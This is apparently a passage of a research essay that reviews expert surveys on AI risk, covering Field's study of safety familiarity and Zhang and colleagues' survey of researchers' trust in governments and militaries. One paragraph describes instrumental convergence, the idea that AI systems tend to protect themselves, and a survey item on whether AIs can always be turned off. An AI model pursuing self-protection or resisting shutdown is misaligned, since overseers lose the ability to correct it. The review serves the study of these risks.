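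Political scientists, soldiers and police officers are hard to find in the large surveys. A political scientist could receive an ESPAI invitation only by publishing at one of the six AI venues. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI, but don't say how many replied. The 2020 survey, the Delphi study and LEAP all included some policy or governance specialists. None of these surveys has published separate results for these three groups, so we can't tell whether they are more worried about AI-enabled power seizure than programmers are.

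They might not be better forecasters either. Grace and colleagues warn that experts often predict badly even in their own subject, citing, among other works, Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, which is about political experts. Still, someone who knows why past coups failed could point out which parts of a scenario are hard to carry out.

### Does knowing more about AI safety change the answer?

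Experts who are more familiar with AI safety research tend to take catastrophic risk somewhat more seriously, but the connection is weak. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several AI safety ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it is wrong.

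People who knew this idea better tended to agree less that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The correlation was −0.30, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers. They also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). In the whole sample, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, and familiarity was almost unrelated to this answer.

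Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is equally possible that people who are already worried are more likely to read about safety. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and the texts barely changed anyone's views. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past the reading.

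About 10% of the 1,090 people invited replied, and Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. There were only about ten safety researchers, but they knew the ideas better than the other participants and worried more, which may explain part of the correlations.

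None of the nine statements concerned dictators, so the results may not carry over to questions about them. Field found that experts tend to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. Those who see it as a tool worry less about catastrophe in general. But a dictator can still use AI that people control, so these experts could, without contradiction, worry more than the others about authoritarian rulers. One participant wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI.

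### Whom AI researchers trust

How worried people are about rulers using AI probably depends on how much they already trust governments and armies. The best comparison of AI researchers with the public on this is several years old. In the autumn of 2019, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) replied, and academics were more likely to reply than others.

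Respondents rated how far they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The organisers then compared the results with similar questions from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults:

| Organisation | Machine-learning researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| US military | 0.73 (those doing research in the US) | 1.56 |

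The researchers also had relatively little trust in the American and Chinese governments. They moderately trusted most large Western technology companies, but not Facebook, and trusted scientific organisations the most.

The public rated the US military among the most trustworthy organisations on the list, while machine-learning researchers rated it near the bottom. People who distrust the military can more easily imagine a general misusing AI, so the researchers might worry more about a military coup than ordinary Americans do. This is a guess, because neither survey asked about coups.

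Researchers and the public agreed more about surveillance. Both groups ranked preventing mass surveillance among the five most important AI issues for companies and governments to manage over the following ten years. Yet researchers, on average, only slightly opposed colleagues building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and they opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons far more strongly. Many researchers seem to have considered mass surveillance a serious danger without concluding that nobody should work on the technology.

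Zhang and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from the United States trusted the Chinese government and military significantly less than those with a first degree from China. The ESPAI question doesn't name any rulers, so these two groups may picture different governments when they read "authoritarian". The share who are seriously concerned could therefore change with the mix of countries in the sample.
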